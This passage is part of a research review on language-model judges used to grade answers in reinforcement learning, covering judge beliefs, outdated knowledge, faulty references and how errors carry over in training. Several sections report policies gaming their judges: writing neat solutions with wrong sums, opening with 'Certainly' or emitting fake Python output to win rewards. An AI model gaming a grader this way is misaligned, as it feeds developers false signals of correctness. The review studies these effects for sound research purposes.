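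Whether an entry was true did slightly affect the judges' scores. Kimi was more generous than the humans overall, by 0.35 points on sentences from true entries but only 0.16 on those from counterfactual ones. On the same sentences, the penalty for counterfactual entries was 0.18 points in DeepSeek's scores and 0.05 in Kimi's. When the researchers told DeepSeek which entries were counterfactual, its scores for those sentences rose by 0.25, and its agreement with the humans fell. These differences are small on a five-point scale. This evidence suggests that a judge's disbelief does not automatically lower an answer's score, and that the large effects in the swapped-reference test require a firm belief and a reference that flatly contradicts it.

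### Questions the judge can't answer itself

A judge's own knowledge should matter more when it has no reference text to grade against. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured this in *No Free Labels* by having models answer questions and also grade other models' answers to the same questions.

The researchers used 200 questions. Forty came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, a common test of chatbots, and finance experts helped write the other 160. Six models answered every question, and three analysts marked each of the 1,200 responses with a correct solution at hand. The researchers dropped the 13% of responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the rest, and the researchers split each judge's verdicts by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

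The table gives agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | No reference, judge had answered correctly | No reference, judge had answered wrongly | Human-written reference, judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
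| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Three of these judges were much worse at grading answers to questions they had got wrong themselves than to questions they had got right. Yi was poor at grading both kinds. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.48 overall but only 0.21 on questions it couldn't answer.

A correct reference brought agreement back up to 0.57 or more on the questions the judges had got wrong, so they mainly lacked the answer. Difficulty could still explain part of the drop, because questions a judge gets wrong are likely to be harder for anyone to grade. Letting a judge write its own reference helped little on the questions it had got wrong, with GPT-4o's kappa rising only from 0.21 to 0.24.

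The original MT-Bench shows how such errors can go unnoticed in a grading system. GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's reference answers, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked were wrong or inconsistent. One reference gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error, so a judge that followed it faithfully would have rejected every correct answer to that question.

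Without the correct answer, a small judge may be unable to grade numerical questions in a specialised science. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on questions about perovskite solar cells. Qwen3-14B had a kappa of 0.67 with the correct answer in its prompt and 0.09 without it, when it accepted 46% of the wrong answers and rejected 41% of the right ones. A frontier model had a kappa of 0.56 without the answer and, unlike Qwen3-14B, was more likely to reject a right answer (31%) than to accept a wrong one (11%). Supplying passages from the scientific literature barely changed these results.

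Low agreement, such as a kappa near zero, can come from guessing as well as from wrong beliefs, and guesses do less lasting harm in training than a consistent preference for one wrong answer. Judges that grade their own answers provide better evidence of wrong beliefs, because the judge and the answering model have the same misconceptions. In *SAGE* (2025), a study of judges that can search, GPT-3.5 graded its own answers to a set of ambiguous questions. It marked 81% correct when it worked from memory and 64% when it saw search results, and the lower figure was close to its score of 0.63 for overlap with the reference answers. GPT-3.5 is very old, however, and some of the 17-point difference may have come from leniency.

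### Accepting answers the judge wouldn't give

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that a judge without a reference answer scores how plausible an answer looks, even when it could work out that the answer is wrong.

Zhou used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each training problem and graded them without a reference answer. DPO then trained it to prefer an answer it had accepted to one it had rejected. A separate program compared the final answers with the correct ones, but neither the judge nor the training used the results.

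Zhou kept the policy weak by turning its thinking off and restricting it to a short, fixed answer format. Before training, it answered 20.9% of the 1,319 test problems correctly, and the judge accepted 71.6% of its answers. After training on the judge's grades, the judge accepted 93.8%, averaged over three runs, and 20.2% were correct. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct one, the judge's acceptance rate barely changed and accuracy rose slightly.

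The newly accepted mistakes were shorter on average than the earlier ones. They were tidy, with no padding or decoration, but their arithmetic was wrong. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families, which had no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers after it. A jury of three model families that had to agree still accepted more than half of them.

Qwen3-4B got 93% of the same problems right when it solved them unaided and with room to think. Belief therefore can't explain why it accepted these answers, which contradicted the ones it would have reached itself.

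### How far acceptance can exceed accuracy

Zhou calls the difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy the judge–truth gap. It follows from the earlier formula for the chance that the judge accepts an answer. The share of right answers accepted is 1 minus the false-reject rate, so subtracting the policy's accuracy leaves:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-accept rate − accuracy × false-reject rate

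Before training, the accuracy was 0.209, the false-accept rate 0.651 and the false-reject rate about 0.036. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which equals 0.716 − 0.209.

The false-accept rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. For this policy the limit was 0.791, and training brought the gap to 0.735. Rad and colleagues kept the error rates fixed in their experiments with faulty verdicts, whereas Zhou's policy changed them by learning which mistakes the judge accepts. In the run that Zhou reports in detail, J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

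A more accurate policy leaves less room for inflation. When Zhou let the policy reason normally on a related set of problems, 84% of its answers were right at the start and the gap reached only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite popular misconceptions, 89% of the policy's answers were true at the start and the gap was −0.04, so the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were true. With Gemma-3-12B in both roles on the mathematics problems, three of five runs showed the inflation and two showed none. Zhou's large gap therefore came from a policy that was kept from reasoning normally on arithmetic, and the experiments don't show the same thing happening with facts.

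The TruthfulQA result also doesn't show that judges of factual answers are hard to fool, because false accepts and false rejects have opposite signs in the formula and can cancel. At the ordinary cut, Yue and Vance's judge had a gap of −0.03 on Llama's answers, almost the same as on TruthfulQA, yet it accepted 49% of the wrong ones. Similarly, the frontier judge of solar-cell answers accepted 23% of them, close to the share that its error rates imply were right (about a fifth), even though it rejected nearly a third of the right answers.

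Factual questions may still differ from arithmetic. A model has to do some work to check a sum, so it may judge by how the solution looks instead. Checking a capital city is mostly a matter of memory, and the model may recall the answer as soon as it reads the question. A judge of facts might therefore rely on belief more than Zhou's judge did, though the 49% suggests that it also accepts many answers about which it has no firm belief.

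### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's attempts to make the judge more careful mostly failed. When a prompt told it to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. But the false-accept rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write "My answer:" and complete the line before comparing its answer with the policy's, which stayed visible throughout. The same change raised J from 0.08 to 0.91 for a Llama-3.1-8B judge.

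A short argument explains why this works. Suppose the judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by producing the same wrong answer, and to do that it must be wrong itself. So:

false-accept rate ≤ the judge's own error rate on those questions

For Qwen3-4B, the limit was about 0.07. The recomputing judge was at 0.719, about ten times the limit, so its supposed recomputation can't have been independent of the answer it was shown. The judge that answered first was well under the limit, because an arithmetic problem has many possible wrong answers, and two independent errors seldom produce the same number.

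Zhou also based the training reward on an even stricter version, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The inflation never started, but the policy's accuracy didn't improve much.

Answering first helps only if the judge can find the answer. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 attempts, without any training, on programming problems, where researchers can check the code by running it. Answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

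### What happens to a misconception

This remedy is less suited to misconceptions. A judge that slips in arithmetic can do better by working more carefully, but more care won't help a judge that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because it will write "Sydney" as its own answer and then compare the response with that.

The limit on false accepts offers no protection when the judge always gives the same wrong answer to a question, because its error rate on that question is 1 and so the limit is also 1. The judge's average error rate over many questions can hide this. In an invented example, a policy is wrong on 20 questions out of 100 and a judge on 7. If the judge's 7 mistakes are all on questions the policy gets right, the judge accepts none of the policy's wrong answers. If all 7 are misconceptions it shares with the policy, the judge accepts 7 of the 20, a false-accept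 rate of 35%. The limit still holds, because it refers to the judge's error rate on the questions the policy gets wrong, which is also 35%. Zhou notes that the method assumes largely independent errors, which models trained on much the same text may not have.

When a judge answers the question itself before grading, its false rejects also depend on what it believes. If it accepts only exact matches to its own answer, it rejects every right answer to a question it gets wrong. The judge in Zhou's tests still accepted 97% of the right answers, but a judge of obscure facts would reject many more.

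The earlier group of three "Canberra", four "Sydney" and one "I don't know" shows what this does to training. With Yue and Vance's rewards, three different judges would produce these advantages:

| Judge | Canberra | Sydney | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any plausible city | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Answers "Canberra" first | +1.21 | −0.94 | +0.13 |
| Answers "Sydney" first | −1.21 | +0.94 | −0.13 |

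The credulous judge discourages the policy from admitting ignorance, but it rewards both cities equally. Making the judge answer the question before grading shifts the reward towards Canberra if its belief is right. If its belief is wrong, the same instruction makes it reward only the false city, when it would otherwise have rewarded both.

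## What if a fact has changed since the judge was trained?

Making a judge answer the question before grading can't correct an outdated belief either. But because an outdated fact used to be true, the policy may have learned both the old answer and the new one, and the judge's belief may be stronger or weaker than an ordinary misconception.

### What a cutoff date means

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data ends. Developers publish it so users know when the model's answers start to become unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the real cutoff can be a few months later than the stated one. The release date is a firmer limit because most models' weights don't change after release. A developer can still add later news through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation.

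A model's knowledge doesn't always stop at a single date either. *LLMLagBench* (2025) looks for the points in time after which a model's answers about events get worse. Most models have one or two such points, and Mixtral-8x22B has three. Some developers don't give a reliable cutoff date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which tests models on statutes amended after 1 November 2024, left out DeepSeek's models for this reason.

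A judge and a policy often have different training cutoffs because they are separate models. A team that keeps the same judge for several generations of policy, so that scores stay comparable, ends up with a judge older than the policy. In research on small models, the judge can be newer. Yue and Vance trained Llama-3.1-8B, which came out in July 2024, and one of their judges was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is about two years newer. An old judge can also grade less reliably even if no facts have changed. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on older models' responses struggle to grade responses from newer, stronger models.

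Models also differ in how often they refuse to answer questions about events after their cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99% of them and Gemma 3-4B only 13%. A judge can't refuse if the prompt demands a Yes or a No. Yue and Vance's score uses only the probabilities of those two words, so a judge that gives "Yes" 2%, "No" 4% and everything else 94% scores the answer at 0.02 / 0.06 = 0.33 and rejects it.

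### A change of pope

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. Llama-3.3-70B came out in December 2024, so its training data can't include the election. Suppose it judges a policy from 2026 on the question "Who is the pope?" and accepts only "Francis". Then suppose the reverse, with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy and a 2026 judge that accepts only "Leo XIV". With Yue and Vance's rewards, the advantages are:

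| Older model | The policy's eight answers | Leo XIV | Francis | "I don't know" | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 8 Leo XIV | 0 | none given | none given | Nothing |
| Judge | 7 Leo XIV, 1 "I don't know" | −0.38 | none given | +2.65 | Abstention |
| Judge | 6 Leo XIV, 1 Francis, 1 "I don't know" | −0.54 | +2.33 | +0.90 | The old answer |
| Policy | 8 Francis | none given | 0 | none given | Nothing |
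| Policy | 7 Francis, 1 "I don't know" | none given | −0.38 | +2.65 | Abstention |

The case in the third row may be quite common when a fact is out of date. Francis was pope for twelve years, so the training data for a 2026 model contains a lot of text that calls him the pope, and the model may still occasionally give his name. If it does so 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one "Francis" for the old judge to reward.

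A newer judge can't teach an older policy the new name, because the policy never produces it. The best the policy can learn is to abstain, which is also the sensible answer for a model from 2024. But some changes are easier to guess. Asked who won an election with two main candidates, the older policy may name the winner by luck, earn the reward, and learn to state as fact something it had no evidence for.

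The newer judge can also be wrong. If the question is who was pope in March 2025, "Francis" is correct, but a judge that relies on the latest fact will reject it. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) suggests that this is a realistic mistake. Models did poorly on legal cases governed by an older version of a statute, yet did well when asked separately about the earlier provisions and the rules for choosing between versions. According to the paper, a model can know both and still fail to compare the dates in a case with the periods when each version applied. A judge that gives its verdict in a single token has little opportunity to make that comparison.

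An outdated answer can look well supported. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of asking whether the undue-burden test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still controls challenges to abortion restrictions in 2026. A model that says yes can name a real case and state its test correctly, but the US Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in June 2022. A judge that checks only whether the case exists and contains the test will accept the answer.

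### Do judges reject recent truths?

Studies of models as fact-checkers disagree about how much the training cutoff matters. *RealFactBench* (2025) compared claims from before 2024 with claims from after 2025 and found that models with older training data did much worse on the later ones. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found the opposite for GPT-4o, which correctly classified 72.57% of claims from before its cutoff and 80.45% of claims from after it. The increase was even larger for GPT-3.5.

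The second result is weaker evidence than it appears. The paper acknowledges that a claim made after the cutoff can be about an event from before it. Fact-checkers also tend to pick claims they suspect are false, so a model that doubts anything unfamiliar might score well on recent claims. That model would often misjudge true claims about recent events.

*Nezha 2* is a film from early 2025, so an old training cutoff may partly explain the dispute over its box-office takings. But the judges were too inconsistent about the figure for that to be the whole explanation.

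### Does a reference correct a stale judge?

A developer can show the judge an up-to-date answer. The experiment by Lee and colleagues, which replaced correct references with wrong ones, gives some idea of whether the judge would follow it. One of their four datasets, FreshQA, labels each question by whether its answer never changes, changes slowly or changes fast. Judges overrode the reference most often on facts that never change and least often on fast-changing ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that models have weaker beliefs about things that change often, and so are more likely to accept what is in the prompt.

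A reference therefore seems able to correct a stale fact more easily than a long-held misconception. This is an inference, since Lee and colleagues didn't give judges a true new answer and compare its effect on the two kinds of error. Their labels also describe the question rather than the judge's belief. The pope's name didn't change from 2013 to 2025, and Francis was very famous, so a judge from 2024 may stick to "Francis" even when the reference gives a different name. But "Leo XIV" is a believable name for a pope, and judges followed believable references much more often than absurd ones.

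Out-of-date knowledge is hard to separate from plain ignorance in this data. GPT-4o's own answers differed from the references on 200 of the 452 questions from an August 2025 version of FreshQA. GPT-5, which is newer, differed on 115. That fits with older models having more outdated facts, but Llama-3.1-70B, from July 2024, differed on only 82.

*FutureBench* (2026) tests models on events after their training cutoff, although the models answer questions instead of judging answers. Without a passage to consult, they got between 1.3% and 10.0% of the questions right. The researchers also gave them passages, some of which contained a planted false answer. Even when the prompt asked them to check the passage, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini adopted more than 91% of the planted answers. Claude 3.7 adopted fewer with that prompt, but mostly because it declined to answer. Of the 247 responses in which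 it stopped adopting the false answer, 243 became abstentions and four became correct. Its accuracy with true passages also fell, from 71.6% to 56.0%.

These models seem to accept a supplied answer easily, true or false, when they know nothing about the event. If judges behave the same way, a correct reference should work well for entirely new events, and an incorrect one would do as much harm. When a fact has changed since training, however, the judge already has an old answer, which it may favor over the supplied one.

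### Checking whether a document is still current

A judge may also need to work out whether an answer's source is out of date. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* with Requests for Comments (RFCs), the documents that define many internet standards. The publisher's index records which RFC replaced which, so the researchers had the right verdicts without any labelling.

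They chose 48 replacements and asked which document specified a technology on a given date. The judges graded four kinds of answer:

- an answer that cited the old RFC after its replacement, which was wrong
- an answer that cited the new RFC, which was right
- an answer that cited the old RFC on a date before the new one existed, which was also right
- a decoy that cited an RFC from a different pair, where a newer RFC had updated the older one without replacing it, so the answer was right.

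The researchers showed judges the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, after removing any sentence that revealed the replacement. In most conditions, the judges also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers counted a wrong answer as caught only if the judge objected that the cited RFC had been replaced.

With a correct record, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong answers. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all of them, so we can learn little about the judges from this. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed the documents they had replaced as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 affected wrong answers each judge caught.

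| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the faulty record than with no record. They usually passed the wrong answer without comment, even though they had both documents. The line "no replacement recorded" was true, but it hurt their performance almost as much as "in force" did. When Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half, every judge again caught fewer wrong answers, although the two draws together covered only 36 separate replacements.

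Warning the judges that the record had gaps restored most of the catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 objected to eight of the 48 decoys, the same number as when it saw only the texts. It had objected to none when it saw the faulty record without a warning. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges probably went back to relying on the texts rather than weighing them against the record.

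These judges followed a faulty record, whereas many of Lee and colleagues' judges overrode a faulty reference. The strength of the judge's belief may explain the difference, since a model is unlikely to hold a strong belief about whether one technical standard replaced another. Shah and colleagues say they can't tell why their judges behaved as they did. The risk for a developer is that the reference list is itself out of date. A list of answers from 2024 would give Francis as the pope, and a judge that followed it would reject "Leo XIV" even if the judge's own knowledge were current.

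An earlier pilot came closer to reference-free judging, because it gave judges only the citation. Gemini objected to all 24 wrong answers but gave the right reason for only 11. In training, the reason would make no difference, because any rejection earns 0. Shah and colleagues also scored each judge by its rate of correct catches minus its rate of false alarms on old citations that were right for their date. The scores were +46 percentage points for Gemini, +21 for Claude, +12 for Gemma and −38 for Qwen 2.5 32B.

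Qwen had the same trouble when it could see both texts. It caught 42 of 48 wrong answers, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 old citations that were right for their date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut those false alarms to five. With the same information, the four judges in the main study each made at most three such mistakes, so a capable judge can often take a date into account if the question states it.

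### What would training on stale verdicts do?

We have found no training experiment that isolates the effect of stale facts in the judge. Yue and Vance varied their judges' strictness and placed errors by hand, but none of their listed experiments varies how recent the facts are. They did test one changed fact, the name of Kazakhstan's capital. Llama answered "Astana" before training and in all six runs with the strict Qwen judge. Both models were released well after the city got its old name back in 2022, so this result doesn't show how a judge that missed the change would affect training.

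*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) comes closest to this situation, using a critic that deliberately behaves like a stale judge. The critic receives a cutoff date and marks an answer wrong if any claim in it relies on later information. An answer may say that a later event was planned, if people knew of the plan by the cutoff, but not that it happened. This is meant to teach models to reason as if from an earlier date. The model being trained sees the cutoff date in the question and can learn a rule that depends on it, whereas a stale judge applies its own cutoff to every question without the model being told the date.

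Yue and Vance found, for other kinds of error, that a policy mostly gives a rewarded wrong answer only to the question it was trained on. A policy that learned to say "Francis" would therefore probably not start naming former holders of other offices. But questions about current office-holders or recent years are recognisably similar, so a judge that rejected most right answers to them might teach the policy to refuse new questions of that kind.

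Those experiments don't establish how large either effect would be. A stale judge also differs from the judges in them because all its errors favour older answers. A policy that knows both the old and the new answers to many questions could learn to prefer the older answer in general, and the false accepts would then spread after all. Researchers could test this with Yue and Vance's method of editing verdicts by hand. They would train a policy on questions whose answers have changed, reward only the old answers, and check how it answers questions about changes that weren't in the training set.

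## Does the trained model repeat wrong answers its judge rewarded?

A policy that learns to call Francis the current pope does limited harm if it gets only that question wrong, but much more if the error also changes its answers to questions outside the training set. Yue and Vance trained policies on one set of questions and tested them on another to measure how much of each kind of grading error carries over.

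### How the experiment worked

The study covers 814 training runs, 417 with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and 397 with Llama-3.1-8B. Each run trained the policy on 750 questions from TriviaQA, PopQA or NaturalQuestions-Open and tested it on about 750 others. Training normally lasted 120 GRPO steps, with the usual rewards of 1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection and 0.5 for "I don't know". Yue and Vance used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves compute by keeping the model's original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones.

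The runs differed mainly in who graded the answers:

| Grader | What it grades by |
|---|---|
| Answer key | Stored correct answers |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Gemma-4-12B, OLMo-2-13B and Granite-3.3-8B | The judge's own beliefs |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model | The judge's own beliefs |
| Qwen3.5-9B with the correct answer in its prompt | The supplied answer |
| Graders with errors placed by hand | Rules that Yue and Vance chose |
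| The untrained policy's own majority answer | Nothing from outside the policy |

They ran the five smaller judges at up to three main levels of strictness: the default cut of 0.5, the strict 35% cut, and a 50% cut in between. When the Qwen judge graded Llama's answers to PopQA questions, the 50% cut was a score of 0.940, and the judge accepted 6% of the wrong answers at that cut.

Yue and Vance checked which answers were right using the answer key and an audit by Sonnet, which saw the correct answer. Human annotators agreed with the audit on 93% of the answers they could settle. Because Sonnet was also one of the graders being tested, Yue and Vance repeated the main comparisons using only the answer key.

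### Rewarded mistakes mostly stay with their questions

A judge may accept a policy's wrong answer because most judges would. To isolate the effect of training, Yue and Vance compared how often the policy's own judge and the other judges accepted wrong answers that had changed during training.

On training questions, the policy's own judge accepted these answers 34 percentage points more often than the others. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. The transfer ratio, which is the effect on new questions divided by the effect on training questions, was 0.09 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.14). It was similarly low at all three cuts. The evidence is a little weaker for Llama alone, where a formal test for a negligible effect on new questions did not reach significance.

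This comparison leaves out mistakes that all the judges reward. When Yue and Vance compared the judges with graders that made random errors, the ratio rose to 0.26. They attribute half to two thirds of the part shared across judges to the form of the answers and the kind of question.

A cleaner test used a grader whose errors had no pattern. Yue and Vance ran each wrong answer, together with its question, through a hash, a function that turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The grader rewarded the answer if the number fell in a fixed 35% of the range. Such a grader might always reward "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and never reward "Toronto" as the capital of Canada, and the policy could find no rule that explains the difference.

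After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the policies' wrong answers to training questions, so the policies had learned many of the rewarded mistakes. On new questions, it accepted 35–36% of their wrong answers, the rate expected by chance.

Yue and Vance looked at rare wrong answers, which the untrained policy had given in two to seven of 32 samples. When the grader rewarded such an answer, it became the policy's final answer to that training question 26% of the time for Qwen and 21% for Llama, compared with 0.5% when the grader didn't reward it. On new questions, answers that the hash would have rewarded were no more likely to become final than the others.

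### Memorising takes more than one visit

Yue and Vance also varied the number of training questions while keeping 120 steps, so each question came up once, twice, five times or ten times. They used TriviaQA and the Qwen judge at its default cut. The share of the policy's wrong answers that the judge accepted was 12 points higher on the second visit to a question than on the first, and 24 to 28 points higher by the fifth. With the number of visits held constant, another 100 training steps added at most 3 points.

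The policy first answers a question before receiving any reward for it, so anything it learns about that particular question can only show when the question is repeated. In the Australia example, a misconception would do the most damage if "Sydney" appeared among the early answers and the question was repeated several times.

Memorised mistakes were common with lenient judges. At the default cut on PopQA, they replaced the policy's original answer on 7 to 19 of every 100 training questions, depending on the judge and the policy. At the 35% cut, they replaced about one in every 100.

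### The cost of a lenient judge

A lenient judge makes the policy worse on new questions even when particular falsehoods don't spread, because the policy never learns to abstain. The table gives results for new PopQA questions, with the Qwen judge at its default cutoff. The final column shows the training reward recalculated using ground truth, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Grader | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | True reward |
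|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Answer key | 79% | 11% | 10% | 83.7 |
| Llama | Lenient judge | 81% | 18% | 1% | 81.7 |
| Qwen | Answer key | 52% | 10% | 38% | 71.4 |
| Qwen | Lenient judge | 62% | 31% | 7% | 65.5 |

The models trained with this judge gave more right answers because they attempted nearly every question, but they also gave many more wrong ones. The untrained models would have scored 80.7 and 65.3, so the training brought almost no improvement on this measure.

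The number of false accepts seems to explain how often the policies guessed. When Yue and Vance trained policies with a grader that made random errors at the judge's rates, those policies abstained on new questions about as often as policies trained with the judge. The judge's particular beliefs had a more limited effect, on which questions the policy guessed on. A policy was more likely to answer a new question instead of abstaining if its own judge was the only one that would have accepted its wrong answer, with a transfer ratio of 0.35 at the default cut. The policy had learned something about which questions its judge was likely to reward it for answering, though it hadn't learned the false answer to that question.

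### Does a grader's correct knowledge spread?

If a judge's false beliefs mostly don't carry over to questions outside the training set, its true beliefs might not either. A grader with the right answers could still teach a policy which of its own answers to trust. Yue and Vance tested this against a simple alternative that needs no training.

They sampled 32 answers to each new question from the untrained policy and counted how many agreed with its usual answer. If a trained policy abstains on 10 of 100 new questions, for example, the untrained policy abstains on the 10 where its samples agree least and gives its usual answer to the other 90. If the trained policy had learned from its grader which answers to trust, it should score higher than the untrained policy does with this method.

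The differences were small. The table gives the score against the rule in points of true reward, and the other columns count changed answers per 100 new questions.

| Grader | Score against the rule | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | −0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Judge shown the correct answer | +1.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
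| Policy's own majority answer | −1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The intervals for Sonnet and for the judge shown the correct answer both include zero. The last row is a control because its grader supplied no outside knowledge, and the policy's answers still shifted in both directions. After subtracting the control's net change, Yue and Vance estimate that the three knowledgeable graders added 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 correct answers per 100 questions.

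Policies trained with the answer key abstained on 45% of the confident errors (wrong answers that at least 20 of the 32 samples agreed on), compared with 26% for the rule. But they also abstained on 22% of the confident right answers, compared with 16% for the rule, and there were about six times as many confident right answers as confident errors.

The information needed to abstain well was already in the untrained models. Yue and Vance used the 750 training questions to fit a simple statistical classifier that predicted from each model's internal activity whether its answer was right. On new PopQA and TriviaQA questions, abstaining according to this classifier scored within 0.4 points of training with the answer key. Training is still useful because the trained model can decide in one attempt instead of 32.

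### A study that found large gains on new facts

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with the same two models and a third, OLMo-2-7B. They also used GRPO on short factual questions, with a judge that saw the correct answer, and removed test questions about facts that appeared in training. The table shows accuracy on the test questions in per cent.

| Policy | Questions | Before training | After training |
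|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 63.5 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 30.2 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 49.4 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 21.4 | 34.1 |

Taking a majority vote over 32 samples from the untrained models gave only marginal gains, so training here did far more than teach the models to give their most common answer. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports a related effect, in which training on rare facts enabled the model to recall common ones it had previously failed to produce.

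Differences in training probably explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues trained on 10,000 questions eight times each, for a total of 80,000 question visits, compared with 3,840 in Yue and Vance's standard run. Yang and colleagues also used a KL penalty weight of 0.001 instead of 0.2, which held the policy much less closely to the untrained model, and they gave no reward for abstaining.

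Some of the gain may also come from the form of the answers. In Yue and Vance's experiments, training on the OLMo judge's grades led Llama to answer NaturalQuestions-Open in full sentences, and it got right about a third of the answered questions that it used to get wrong. The audit accepted a few of these answers leniently, but most were plain corrections. Yang and colleagues don't think leniency explains their results, because their judge accepted none of the wrong answers in a sample of 200 that humans also marked.

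Either way, the policy didn't get the missing facts from its grader. Yang and colleagues found that the untrained models, given 256 attempts, could usually produce the answers that emerged after training. Training took answers the model could already give, but seldom did, and made them its most likely ones. Yue and Vance's conclusion that a grader's knowledge doesn't carry over beyond the training questions therefore seems too strong for long runs with a weak penalty, at least if "knowledge" includes the general benefit of being rewarded for right answers.

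Rewarding true answers to thousands of questions favours better recall in general. A judge's scattered mistakes about capitals and popes don't obviously do a matching general harm, because they don't all favour any one behaviour. They would if they followed a rule. For example, a hypothetical judge that tends to mistake a country's largest city for its capital would reward "Sydney" for Australia and "Toronto" for Canada, and the policy could learn to answer "Lagos" for Nigeria without ever training on that question.

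### False accepts that follow a pattern

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested rules of this kind with sums of decimal numbers. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model for a single pass through the problems. The models could not memorise a rewarded answer, so any false accept that became more common had to be spreading to new problems.

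When the grader accepted wrong answers at random, the models learned more slowly, but the final result changed little. Errors that followed a pattern the models could learn did lasting damage. When the grader accepted any number close enough to the right one, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50 and accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models began their answers with that word and again stopped short of normal accuracy. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

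The grader's error rate before training didn't predict these outcomes. Very few responses need to contain the word when training begins, because training makes such responses common. Egashira and colleagues also tried a pattern that the models could hardly exploit. It only delayed learning, which fits the hash experiment's result.

Real judges of mathematics can have this kind of weakness. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with judges that were not shown the correct answers. Training ran for 150 steps, with eight problems per step from a set of 5,473, so few problems can have come up twice. The table shows the results on 200 held-out problems.

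| Policy | Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

In a control run that rewarded correct answers, the 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by about 5 points, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge came from the judge's grades. The 0.5B policy made no detectable gain even in the control, so for that model only the falls in accuracy are evidence that the judges' grades did harm.

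One accepted answer worked correctly through a problem about three children's drawings and then gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. A policy can write a neat solution with a wrong final sum for any problem. Zhou's judge likewise accepted far more wrong answers to unseen arithmetic problems after training, but not to the factual questions of TruthfulQA. An answer of one or two words gives the policy much less room to find a style that its judge rewards.

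Yue and Vance found the same exception for factual questions. They built a grader that accepted 80% of wrong answers at least five words long. In all eight runs, the policies trained with it wrote longer answers to new questions. The transfer ratio was 0.67, compared with 0.01 for the mistakes the hash selected.

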